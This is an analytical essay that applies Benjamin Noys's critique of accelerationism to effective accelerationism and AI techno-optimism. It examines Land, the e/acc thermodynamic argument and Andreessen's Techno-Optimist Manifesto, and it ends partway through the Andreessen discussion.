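# Benjamin Noys's critique of accelerationism, applied to effective accelerationism (e/acc) and AI techno-optimism

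## What Noys means by accelerationism and why he rejects it

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up the processes of capitalism and technology rather than resist them. Left accelerationists want to redirect capitalist technology towards a post-capitalist society. Right accelerationists, of whom the British philosopher Nick Land is the best known, want to intensify capitalism for its own sake. The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys brought the word into philosophy as a term of criticism, and some of the people he criticised then adopted it for themselves. Since 2022 an online movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, has pressed for fast, lightly regulated development of AI and other technology.

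Noys worked out most of his critique before e/acc existed, and he aimed it mainly at writers who saw acceleration as a way out of capitalism. Supporters of e/acc are not looking for a way out, so the arguments that depend on that hope do not apply to them, though others may.

### Origin of the term

Noys is a professor of critical theory with a doctorate from Sussex University, according to Wikipedia's article *Benjamin Noys*. In his book on accelerationism, *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2014) dates his interest in the subject to the early 1990s, when he was writing a thesis on the French writer Georges Bataille. He came across the work of Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group around Land at the University of Warwick, while also reading about the New Right and its aim to "dissolve" the state. He called the combination "Deleuzian Thatcherism", after the philosopher Gilles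 Deleuze, whose vocabulary Land was using to praise the market.

Noys (2008) used the word "accelerationism" in *Accelerationism*, a blog post published on 20 October 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. The post described an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse. On this view, if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, radicals should radicalise capitalism. Noys said he had coined the term, unless someone had proposed it without his knowledge. It had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), which Noys had read, and he later attributed the borrowing to his unconscious.

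By June 2010 the blog Marginal Utility (2010) was quoting a tighter definition from Noys: "the immanent radicalisation of capital's own dynamic of deterritorialisation". Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari used "deterritorialization" for the way capitalism loosens people, money and desire from fixed places and rules. Noys discussed accelerationism in a few pages of his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and *Malign Velocities* followed in 2014. Even Land credits Noys with the name in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, though he holds that the idea was already complete in 1972.

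Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, presents accelerationism in *Nowhere Fast* (2023) more as a response to the 2008 crash, and to the question of why no postcapitalist world came out of it, than as a continuation of 1990s theory. Noys also connects the revival with the crash, but he and Colquhoun disagree about how far it continues the earlier theory. Noys criticises the later writers partly by criticising the theorists they supposedly follow, so a reader who accepts Colquhoun's account will want separate arguments against each group.

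### The theories Noys had in mind

Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) describes capitalism as a system that sets desire loose and then ties it down again, above all in the family. Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or to go further into the market's own movement. They lean towards going further, and take from Nietzsche the advice to "accelerate the process", which they hoped would make capitalism melt down. Noys grants that this is one extreme moment in a book that also offers other paths. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* finds Noys's case persuasive and stresses how much Deleuze and Guattari owe to Nietzsche. Noys (2025) says in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that he had underestimated this influence.

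The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard replied in *Libidinal Economy* (1974) that Deleuze and Guattari had not gone far enough, because they still imagined a desire outside capitalism that capitalism fed on. For Lyotard there was only capitalism's own desire. In his most notorious passage, he wrote that the English unemployed who went into the mines and factories "enjoyed the mad destruction of their organic body", and enjoyed losing their families and villages too. The French word for this is *jouissance*, an enjoyment so intense that nobody can tell it apart from pain. Lyotard lost most of his friends on the left over the passage, and he later called the work his "evil book".

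In the 1990s Land and the CCRU restated the idea in the language of cyberpunk fiction and dance music. Land called for "ever more uninhibited marketization" and treated capital as a process that drives itself. He borrowed the historian Fernand Braudel's distinction between markets and capitalism, which Braudel saw as a monopolistic "anti-market". Braudel liked markets because they were local and people could control them, but Land liked them as enormous cybernetic forces that nobody could control and that would break out of capitalism once the state stopped interfering.

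Land later moved towards neoreaction, the anti-democratic thought of the programmer Curtis Yarvin. Noys wrote in 2014 only that this turn made criticism superfluous, which looks like a mistake in hindsight. Cunningham (2015) points out in *A Marxist heresy?*, a review of the book, that Land's later writings drop the idea of a future beyond capitalism. The argument that acceleration will not lead out of capitalism is therefore no objection to Land's later position, since he no longer wants a way out.

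The left accelerationists are the most recent of Noys's targets. In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued that the left should "repurpose" the infrastructure of the present free-market order for common ends instead of destroying it. Noys answered them in the short essay *Days of Phuture Past* (2013) and in the conclusion of *Malign Velocities*. He makes four independent arguments across these texts.

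### Argument 1: total immersion in capital leaves no way to tell a radical strategy from capital's own

Noys finds this problem in the quarrel among the French theorists. Lyotard accused Deleuze and Guattari of keeping desire as a safe place outside capitalism. The sociologist Jean Baudrillard then accused all three of nostalgia and proposed death as the one thing capitalism could not absorb. Lyotard had already replied to an earlier version of this argument that capitalism could absorb it. In each round, somebody gave up another position from which to judge capitalism. Noys concludes that, by the end, the difference between a radical strategy and "the strategy of capital" seems to have disappeared completely.

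Noys contrasts this with Marx, who also thought that history advances by its bad side. Marx supported workers who fought for a shorter working day, and did not argue that factories should get worse so that workers would revolt. He could welcome some of what capitalism did and oppose the rest because he judged it by a standard that did not come from capitalism, that of a just society.

Without such a standard, any failure of the market can be attributed to not going far enough. Noys finds this argument both in the CCRU's work and in the politics of austerity after 2008, when politicians with very different aims from the CCRU's blamed public spending and regulation for holding the economy back.

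Marx remarked that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, and Deleuze and Guattari took this as an invitation to break through the barrier. Noys replies that capitalism lives by running into its limits and overcoming them, so the wish to break through is part of how it normally works. Cunningham considers this perhaps the central argument of the book. He adds that the speed of capitalism can count as historical progress only from the standpoint of some non-capitalist future, and that without such a future only movement is left to celebrate.

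Williams and Srnicek can reply with their distinction between speed and acceleration. Speed, which they think Land mistook for acceleration, stays within fixed capitalist rules. Acceleration in their sense is "navigational", an experimental search through a wider space of possibilities. This would give them a way to distinguish their own strategy from capital's.

Noys tests the distinction on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than any human can perceive. Williams and Srnicek describe such trading as a new extreme, but they call the systems stupid and cannot endorse them. Unlike Land, who could point to capitalism as it is and say "more of this", they have to put acceleration off until after a revolution, which is to come about in the traditional Marxist way, from the conflict between labour and capital. Noys also asks why a wider range of possibilities should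 call for acceleration. He quotes the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought that a free society might grow tired of development and leave some possibilities unused.

Cunningham reaches a similar verdict more briefly, arguing that steering differs from speeding up and that the important word in the manifesto is "repurposing". This seems right. The distinction protects left accelerationists from the first argument, but it does so by bringing back collective control over production, an old socialist idea that has little to do with speed. The first argument still applies fully to anyone whose only standard is more of the same.

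### Argument 2: accelerationists take capitalism's flattering image of itself for the truth

Noys says that accelerationists are still captivated by capitalism's "fantasmatic self-image of accelerated production". In *Malign Velocities* he argues that the rate of return on capital investment has declined since the 1970s, which led to a massive switch into debt. Over the same period, new computing technology greatly sped up finance, which made capitalism look dynamic while the underlying economy slowed down. He relies on Gopal Balakrishnan, who argued in 2009 that the period's landmarks were things like mobile phones, luxury shopping and subprime loans. For Noys, the end of the dot-com boom in March 2000 and the crisis of 2008 showed how little substance the image had.

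One of his cases comes from Detroit, where techno musicians in the 1980s modeled their sound on the new robot production lines. Radical black workers had already argued in the 1970s that much of what management presented as new automation was the old practice of running the line faster under unsafe conditions.

Noys thinks the image has some basis in fact, because prices, credit and the pressure to accumulate do govern people's lives and make life feel faster. The mistake is to conclude from this feeling that there is an independent force one could join. He calls the underlying belief a fantasy of "self-engendering production", in which capital seems to breed more capital by itself, without the people who do the work.

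The argument contains two independent claims. The first is that capitalism is slower than it looks. This is an empirical claim about the decades before 2014, and a lasting rise in productivity would count against it. The second is that economic growth depends on people and social arrangements, however automatic it appears. This claim is about what produces growth, and it could hold in a boom as well as in a slump.

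### Argument 3: speeding through work turns misery into jouissance and leaves the problem of labour unsolved

Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" because employers try to minimise the labour they need, yet labour time remains the measure and source of wealth. Workers are therefore necessary but always at risk of losing their jobs to machines. Noys reads accelerationism as an attempt to escape this contradiction by merging the worker with the machine. The merged worker would improve as the machine does, and Noys jokes about "Labor 2.0, or 2.1".

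His third chapter examines this wish through a psychoanalytic case. In 1919 Victor Tausk described a former philosophy student, Natalija A., who believed that her former fiancé was controlling her with a machine shaped like her own body. Tausk thought she had projected her estrangement from her body onto an imaginary device. Deleuze and Guattari objected that such machines are real, part of the production of desire, and they welcomed the break-up of the self that she feared. Noys thinks they passed over her fear too quickly. He takes from the case the idea of friction, that the body does not fit smoothly into the machine and that trying to make it fit hurts. He finds the fantasy at its most extreme in Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), where a young man rides inside a V-2 rocket and has no part in steering it.

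Accelerationists redescribe the pain as enjoyment or release. Lyotard claims that the ruined worker is enjoying himself. Land wrote that the labour market "blurs into meatgrinder", and Noys thinks Land saw both destruction and release in this. Noys calls the contemporary version a "postgraduate disorder", the outlook of people who enter the job market late, usually in debt, and would rather imagine dissolving into a machine than imagine decades of dull work. He does not deny the appeal, and he thinks the exaggeration reflects something true about work, which is that people must have it to count as full citizens and often cannot live on it. He cites Franco Barchiesi's study of South Africa after apartheid, where even people with jobs could not get by because of the costs of privatised healthcare, transport and housing.

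This is the most speculative of the four arguments. A case history from 1919 and a novel can illustrate a fantasy, but they are not evidence that a given writer holds it, still less that people and machines will never work together well. The economic half of the argument does not depend on the psychoanalysis. If people depend on wages to live and machines take over their work, somebody still has to decide how those people will live, however fast the transition is.

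### Argument 4: accelerationists look to the past and the future and cannot say who acts now

In *Days of Phuture Past* Noys points out that Williams and Srnicek find most of their examples in the past, including the space programmes, Soviet experiments with computers in economic planning, and Project Cybersyn, Chile's cybernetic planning scheme under Salvador Allende. They hope to release the potential of these projects in the future, but Noys says they leave what should happen in between "hanging". Their manifesto does propose some steps, such as left-wing think tanks, media reform and rebuilding the power of the working class. Noys shares some of these aims but finds them "hardly accelerationist". He associates them with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whose followers speak of a long march through the institutions, and remarks that the institutions are no longer there to march through.

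Cunningham agrees that left accelerationism has no agent of its own and asks who is supposed to do the repurposing, and when. He suspects a small group of experts would do it, because the manifesto calls for a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of free-market intellectuals. He is otherwise more sympathetic than Noys. He welcomes the return to planning and the refusal to treat abstraction as bad in itself, and prefers both to the apocalyptic mood of much recent left-wing theory.

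In 2021 Noys gave a talk whose abstract said that theorists should "de-invent the future and return to the present". In Xenogothic's *The Slow Cancellation of… Sorry, What Were We Talking About?* Colquhoun objects that they had never left the present. The critic Mark Fisher spent years diagnosing the left's inability to act in it, and for Williams and Srnicek speculation starts from current conditions and intervenes in them. Colquhoun says Noys ought to remember this, since he took part in the blog debates where Williams first made the case. Colquhoun admits to judging the talk from its abstract alone and offers to withdraw the criticism if a recording proves it wrong.

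The objection works against the wording of the abstract but is weaker against the 2013 essay, where the complaint is narrower. Someone can study the present closely, as Fisher did, and still be unable to name anyone in a position to change it. But the fourth argument applies only to the left. Land does say who acts, since he thinks capital does. To answer him, Noys has to return to the second argument and deny that capital can act by itself.

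### Why Noys does not recommend slowing down

Noys rejects accelerationism but mostly does not favour deceleration either. He quotes the Italian theorist Franco Berardi's proposal for a civilisation of withdrawal and "frugal expectations", and replies that many people already have frugal expectations. He is more sympathetic to Timothy Brennan, who drew on Cuba to imagine a socialism with "the pleasures of a slower pace", because Brennan at least offers a different kind of pleasure from those that advertising promises. But he still suspects Brennan's vision of the same sort of nostalgia that he finds in the left accelerationists.

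In his seventh chapter, Noys develops an alternative drawn from the German critic Walter Benjamin. Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of history, but Benjamin suggested in 1940 that they might instead be the passengers' attempt to pull the emergency brake. Noys connects this with Benjamin's 1932 radio talk for children about the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879. The Scottish bridge collapsed in a storm, and a train carrying, by Benjamin's count, two hundred people fell into the water. The stationmaster sent a second locomotive to look. Its driver saw the gap by moonlight and braked so hard that the engine nearly left the rails.

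If the train had only slowed down, it would have stayed on the same track and reached the gap a little later. Noys therefore treats the brake as an interruption, after which people can decide what to build and for what purpose. He does not want to give up technology or return to an earlier form of society, and he agrees with the playwright Bertolt Brecht that one has to start not from the good old things but from "the bad new ones". Unlike the accelerationists, he thinks people have to choose among the new things and reject some.

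His practical programme is more modest than his theory. He wants to decommodify life, making people less dependent on wages and markets for what they need, through campaigns to defend benefits and return privatised services to public control. His example is a campaign by workers and students at the University of Sussex against the outsourcing of support jobs. Here he identifies people who are already acting, which he thinks Williams and Srnicek fail to do. On a larger scale he has the same difficulty, and he admits that the institutions and collective forms such a politics would need are "particularly absent".

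## What Noys himself has said about e/acc and AI

Noys has written one paragraph about e/acc, in the preface to the 2025 edition of *Malign Velocities*. His comments on AI are just as brief, and the most useful comes from a January 2020 interview, about two years before e/acc began. Neither is a full critique of the movement, so readers have to infer most of how his work applies to it.

### Remarks on technology before e/acc, 2016 to 2020

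By the mid-2010s Noys was turning his attention to the right. In October 2016 he debated leading accelerationists at a theatre in Brussels. In his text for the event, published by the Kaaitheater, he said that his polemic with them had "exhausted its novelty" and that he would rather discuss futures that were reactionary, "if not fascist". He warned that accelerationists had no monopoly on the future, since reactionaries could also use technology "to malign ends". The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, an account of his research and its influence up to 2020, mentions that he planned a further project on the far right's uses of technology.

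In August 2019 the arts website Exploding Appendix (2019) asked Noys in a questionnaire whether technology would liberate humankind. He answered "No". He argued that technology is not a neutral tool, because existing relations of production and power shape it, and that "technology would itself have to be liberated". If he is right, left accelerationists cannot simply take over the present infrastructure and use it for better ends, because its owners have built their purposes into it. He also declined to add the usual disclaimer that he was no Luddite, writing that the Luddites "grasped the violence of their own displacement by machines" and were not simply against technology.

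*Professor Ben Noys* (2020), an edited phone interview published on 4 January by the cryptocurrency site CoinDesk, is mostly about money. Noys thought cryptocurrency appealed to the extreme right because it is entirely digital and free of central control, which suits people who want to dissolve institutions, but is also encrypted against interference, so its owners keep it. Enthusiasts can welcome capitalism at its most extreme and still preserve the hierarchy between those with wealth and those without. In the more extreme neoreactionary circles, he said, this becomes the belief that the wealthy are better than the rest, and that people who embrace risk and speculation are the new lords.

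The interviewer asked whether this was an argument by analogy, in which a hierarchy of money supports hierarchies of race or sex. Noys cited Land, who in his view comes close to racialised positions while saying that he embraces only pure capitalism. This is evidence about Land and other neoreactionaries, not about most owners of cryptocurrency, and Noys allowed that currencies free of government need not serve the right. The argument applies to e/acc in a more limited way, because deregulation can remove the state's control over a technology while leaving private power over it intact.

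AI came up when the interviewer asked about the idea that technological progress is outside human control, like the opening of Pandora's box. Noys said the idea now took the form "AI will realize itself whether we like it or not". He was critical of it, but he thought people really had given up many possible ways of controlling, managing or developing technology, and had left these to the market. He called this a limit of political imagination: "We can't imagine taking control or regulating." So he accepted that technology was largely out of public control at the time, but denied that it had to be, since people could in principle take back the means of control they had given up.

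He did not say how. Asked for his own answer to the problem of technology, he admitted that the accelerationists at least had one ("accelerate, engage more, speed things up"), while his was "more critical or negative". He wanted to be neither a Luddite nor an accelerationist. He was presumably using "Luddite" in its everyday sense of someone hostile to machines, not taking back what he had said about the historical Luddites a few months earlier. The University of Chichester attributes a more positive aim to him, a "democratic and collective engagement with technology", but does not describe any institution that would carry it out. Noys had told Exploding Appendix that he found it difficult to make positive statements, and that this perhaps limited his work.

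Another interview from these years, Exploding Appendix's *Podcast 15* (August 2020), covers the history in *Malign Velocities*, from Italian Futurism to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. It too predates e/acc.

### Four sentences on e/acc

The art journal e-flux published the new preface as *The Corpse of Accelerationism* on 14 November 2025, a few weeks before the book came out. In it, Noys says that accelerationism has mostly died out, especially on the left. He gives it some credit for questioning the technophobia of parts of the left, but says that the technophilia it offered instead was "largely just an inversion". He cites the debates about AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a sign that two of the questions behind accelerationism are still pressing: whether machines will replace people, and who controls technology.

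Apart from this, Noys mentions language models in the preface only as part of the decay of the internet. He describes an online world dominated by a few corporations, where state agents operate and bots take up more and more space. He compares the bots to spam, which by one estimate made up 90 percent of daily email traffic in the early 2010s, and calls spam a precursor to some forms of contemporary AI. The comparison suits programs that flood a platform with unwanted text, but since spam didn't do work that people had done before, it says little about whether machines will replace workers.

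Noys thinks accelerationism persists in far-right violence and in the upper levels of the corporate world. Some violent racists use the word for attacks that they hope will speed up social conflict. He likens these attacks to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when people on the far right committed violent acts to destabilise the state and encourage authoritarian solutions. He discusses the corporate version, e/acc, in four sentences.

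Noys says that supporters of e/acc want technology to keep human consciousness going, "or whatever replaces that consciousness", and to carry it across the universe. They borrow from Land and from science fiction. They want deregulated development of technology, especially AI, so that people can transcend "the meat", as the novelist William Gibson called the body. Noys concludes that accelerationism here converges with the capitalist marketplace. Gibson's fiction contains vast corporations that may have become conscious beings. Noys reads this as a dystopian idea, which he says e/acc turns into "the promise of a radical new future".

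The phrase about whatever replaces human consciousness matters because there will still be people to benefit if human consciousness spreads through the universe, but if something else takes its place, supporters of e/acc need a reason to think the replacement is worth having. Noys does not ask what reason they would give.

In his remark about Gibson, Noys identifies a change of attitude but doesn't show that the new attitude is mistaken. Someone could agree that corporations are becoming intelligent in some sense and welcome it. His older argument that capital cannot act without the people who do the work is a better reply. But elsewhere in the preface he writes that Gibson's "vast, possibly even intelligent, megacorporations" are "certainly with us". If he meant this literally, he would be conceding that corporations direct themselves and disputing only whether to welcome it. Given what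 he has written before, he probably means it loosely.

Noys treats both far-right violence and e/acc as evidence of "the strength and persistence of right accelerationism". The label fits e/acc to the extent that its supporters want less regulation and borrow from Land. But they want faster technology, whereas racist attackers want social conflict, and Noys does not show that the two groups share anything beyond the name and a general place on the right.

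He also names nobody in the movement, not even Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who promotes e/acc online as "Beff Jezos", or Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. He quotes no e/acc text, so readers have nothing to check his summary against. He takes no position on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, one of the main points of dispute between e/acc and its critics.

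The material about the second edition adds little. The abstract in Noys's university repository still presents accelerationism as a symptom of the misery of labour, and does not mention e/acc or AI. *Prof. Benjamin Noys, 'Malign Velocities'*, a University of Chichester notice for a launch event on 26 February 2026, recommends the book in a time of "tech billionaires and AI hype", but the notice is unsigned, so the phrase may not be his.

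### Argument 5: accelerationists turn technology into myth and lose sight of who controls it

The preface also adds an argument to the four in Noys's earlier work. He offers Futurism as a warning about where accelerationism may end up. The poet F. T. Marinetti founded Italian Futurism, an avant-garde movement, with a manifesto in 1909. In a passage that Exploding Appendix quotes, he announced a new "beauty of speed" and admired a racing car whose pipes resembled "a serpent with explosive breath". The movement had both anarchist and proto-fascist tendencies, and its Russian counterpart leaned left. Noys thinks this variety obscured a shared commitment to an "aesthetic politics of myth", which turns technology "from a social reality into a mythic force".

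Myth in this sense is a way of thinking that turns technology from something people make and control into a force with a destiny. Marinetti, for example, tells his readers that the car roars and is more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, an ancient Greek statue, but not who built it, who owns it or who has to get out of its way. Noys objects that this way of thinking may push aside the question of who controls technology or, in older terms, the means of production. If technology moves by itself, people can't direct it and can only join it. He calls merging with technology a "pseudo-solution".

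Noys does not develop this argument for e/acc, but his 2020 remark about AI suggests how he might. The sentence "AI will realize itself" leaves out the companies, investors and governments that decide what to build. This objection resembles his older complaint that accelerationists believe capitalism's flattering self-image, but it does not depend on how fast the economy is actually moving. Even if AI transformed the economy within a few years, particular people would still have chosen to build it, and particular people would own it.

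He takes part of the argument from Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim, whose *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022) compares accelerationists with critics such as the French thinker Bruno Latour, who wrote about the earth as "Gaia". Noys says they found irrationalism in both camps, including the embrace of myth as something that constitutes human thinking. It follows, though Noys does not say so, that people who describe AI as an unstoppable doom ignore human decisions just as thoroughly as people who describe it as salvation.

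Supporters of e/acc could reply that the claim that nobody can stop AI is not mythical. They may mean that each company or state develops AI because it expects its rivals to, so none can stop alone, even though people make every decision. To answer this, Noys would need evidence about whether rivals can reach and keep agreements, and he offers none.

They could also agree that people control technology and say that the right people already do, namely the firms that build it and the customers who pay for it. The argument about myth doesn't answer this, because it only reopens the question of control. To show that private control is wrong, Noys has to rely on what he says about work and wages in the book itself.

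### What Noys corrected in his own work

According to the University of Chichester, Noys had already argued in a 2018 chapter that accelerationism is best seen as an aesthetic phenomenon, one that turns politics into art and celebrates technology instead of understanding it. In the preface, Noys attributes much of this to Friedrich Nietzsche, whose influence he says the first edition underestimated. Accelerationists owe to Nietzsche their aggressive tone, contempt for bourgeois culture, hostility to metaphysics and embrace of myth. Noys now draws on two critical studies that became easier to get in English after 2014: Domenico Losurdo's *Nietzsche, the Aristocratic Rebel*, published in translation in 2020, and *The Destruction of Reason* by the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, reissued in 2021.

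Part of the problem is Nietzsche's open defence of aristocracy. Noys thinks that right accelerationists are happy to adopt his "politics of caste, selection, and annihilation". He sees a further problem in Nietzsche's attack on reason, because it also affects the left. If no standards of reason hold generally, a political position ultimately rests on somebody's will. Left accelerationists who accept this have what Lukács called a left ethics with a right-wing epistemology. Their aims may be egalitarian, but they can no longer show that those aims are better than Land's.

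Noys says that his own work was open to the same criticism, because it adopted a Nietzschean kind of politics "that depended on will and choice". He gives no example, but a plausible one is the emergency brake he took from Walter Benjamin, since pulling it is a sudden decision and the image doesn't indicate when to pull it or who should. The correction matters for any reply to e/acc because, if politics comes down to will, neither Noys, who chooses interruption, nor supporters of e/acc, who choose speed, can show that the other is wrong. He needs standards of reason that apply to both. In the preface he says that someone must answer the assault on reason, but he doesn't give the answer himself.

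The new diagnosis is hard to test. Noys mentions some figures on the fringes of accelerationism who have turned towards reason and Hegel, and admits that this "would seem to contradict my analysis". He answers that they are still Nietzschean because they emphasise will. But if both attacking reason and embracing it show Nietzsche's influence, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim. He also gives no evidence that e/acc in particular owes anything to Nietzsche. The only sources he names for it are Land and science fiction, and a movement can borrow from Land without adopting his views on caste and selection.

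## What e/acc takes from Nick Land and what it changes

Supporters of e/acc take from Land the idea that capitalism is a self-reinforcing process and a kind of intelligence. They disagree with him about whether the process has a purpose and what it will do to humans. They also disagree with each other. Verdon wants intelligence to move into non-biological forms and spread to the stars, while Andreessen looks forward to 50 billion or more prosperous people.

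### Land's feedback loop

In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land starts from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat works by negative feedback. It turns the heating down when the room gets too warm, so the temperature stays about the same. In positive feedback, a change produces more of the same change. Land treats "deterritorialization" as Deleuze and Guattari's word for this runaway change, and he says it has always been accelerationism's only real subject.

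His argument about capitalism has four steps:

1. Commerce and industry reinforce each other. For example, sales pay for better machines, better machines make cheaper goods, and cheaper goods find more buyers.
2. As the loop tightens it becomes more autonomous, which for Land is the same as saying that it automates itself.
3. Because the loop appeals to nothing beyond itself, it has no purpose except its own growth. "It grows in order to grow."
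4. Humans therefore do not direct it. Mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

AI appears only at the end of this essay, where Land pictures it spreading throughout other technologies, from drone logistics to genomics. He had been more explicit in 1993, when he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity (quoted in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*). On this view, capitalism has been turning into AI all along, and it will no longer need people once machines can supply the intelligence that people now supply.

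The first step is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. Noys's objection to "self-engendering production" applies here, because the loop may still depend on people. Positive feedback also tends to stop when something it needs runs out, as a fire does when it has burned its fuel.

Land himself accepts that people have held capitalism back. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, an interview by the philosopher Vincent Lê, he calls capitalism an "anomalous breakout phenomenon" and says the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening". He also recalls a period of "neoreactionary despair", when politics seemed to be destroying capitalism in the West. If institutions contained it before, they might do so again. Land answers by comparing the problem to Calvinism, in which people must act even though God has already settled the outcome. He thinks providence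 is the stronger side of that puzzle, but he admits theologians never solved it.

Land also defines capital as whatever consistently speeds society up, and concludes that left accelerationism can't succeed. His definition guarantees this conclusion, because he would have to count even a publicly owned laboratory as capital if it sped up technology.

### The e/acc argument from thermodynamics

Verdon announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. Several users replied asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, he and a pseudonymous co-author gave a fuller answer in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). *Notes* starts from physics and reaches capitalism only after explaining life and intelligence.

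They rely on dissipative adaptation, a theory associated with the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source of energy drives a collection of matter, the matter may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. Verdon and bayeslord put this more strongly. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts it into entropy. They then argue as follows:

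- Living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster.
- Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since it lets living things find patterns that lead to resources.
- States and companies are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence", a point for which a footnote credits Land.
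- Regulators cannot steer such a system well. They have incomplete information and crude models, and corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads downwards.
- Regulation also reduces variety. Verdon and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, and infer that a civilisation adapts faster when it allows more kinds of experiment.

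They conclude that people should have "faith" in this process, speed it towards a "technocapital singularity" and follow the "will of the universe".

AI matters here because more intelligent systems should be better at finding resources, so selection should favour them. Verdon and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and they think intelligence will have to become non-biological to reach it. They recommend working directly on the technologies that would make this possible.

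Verdon and bayeslord welcome whatever replaces human consciousness because they expect it to be conscious too. They say "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. This claim rests on their assumption that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. But their own reasoning implies that selection would favour an unconscious system if it could do the same work with less energy. Even conscious successors might have no use for humans.

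A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Verdon against the charge that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter says that Verdon doesn't expect this, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that the real disagreement is over whether markets keep AI aligned with what people want. The first point is a reason to avoid the outcome but doesn't make it less likely. The second is more substantial, but markets respond to people who can pay, and prices often leave out harm to anyone outside the transaction.

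### Does physics give people a reason to accelerate?

Verdon and bayeslord say that their principle derives from work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In a simple form, Crooks's theorem is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy that the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. When σ is large, the process is very unlikely to run backwards. Eggs scramble and do not unscramble.

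Crooks's theorem compares a process with its own reversal. It does not show that, of two different processes, the one that produces more entropy is more likely to happen, because that also depends on how easily matter can reach each outcome. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds do not noticeably turn into graphite because the change is far too slow. Thermodynamics alone therefore can't show how fast anything will happen, which is a serious gap for a movement about speed. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies a more ambitious principle at the core of e/acc, one that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. The theorem does not establish this principle, since a process can turn free energy into heat very quickly without being intelligent, as a forest fire does.

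Even if the physics were right, that would not mean people should help. One reader of the e/acc notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, saying the universe wants her nutrients back. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives the family no reason to refuse treatment.

A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports putting this objection to supporters, who answered that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Their answer replaces the claim that growth is good with the claim that it is inevitable, in which case nobody needs a movement to bring it about. Supporters could say that only the destination is fixed and people can still choose the speed, which is how Lê describes politics in his conversation with Land. But then they would need a reason to want to get there sooner,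 and they can't get that reason from physics.

The argument works better with an explicit value added. Someone who thinks that conscious, intelligent life is good, and that more of it is better, could use physics and biology to work out how to get more. Verdon and bayeslord come close to this when they call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that people should maintain. Critics can then dispute the value directly, for instance by asking why the total amount of intelligence should matter more than the people alive now.

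Their case against regulators is the strongest part of the notes, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Governments often understand new technology badly, but companies face the same uncertainty. Variety also helps a population only if the population survives the experiments that fail. It does survive them for most products, but e/acc and its critics disagree about whether it would survive a failure of very advanced AI, so an argument from variety can't settle the question.

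### Andreessen's techno-capital machine

Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues mostly from economics in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in developed countries and natural resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever.

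He thinks free markets are the best way to organise that technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that the relevant knowledge is spread among buyers and sellers and that no central planner can collect it. Like Verdon and bayeslord, he calls the market "a form of intelligence". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value and the other 98 percent goes to society. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But the estimate is an average, so it doesn't show that every technology is beneficial or how evenly people share the 98 percent.

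Andreessen, crediting Land, calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine". In his version, technology lowers prices, so people can afford more, and their demand leads entrepreneurs to create new products, which creates more work. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to keep this spiral going.

Land and Andreessen both describe positive feedback, but Andreessen says it benefits people. "It serves us", he writes of the machine, and he says that people will always be the masters of technology. Under his definition, the process also needs deliberate human effort and has enemies who could stop it, while Land's continues whether or not anyone intends it. Andreessen concedes that machines take some choices away from people when they make decisions for them, but he thinks the freedom that comes with material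 abundance more than makes up for this.

Andreessen includes AI because he wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He expects AI to make workers more productive, which raises wages and, in turn, demand, with no upper limit. He cites David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage in response to the worry that AI will replace workers. Under this principle, even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Andreessen concludes that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology.

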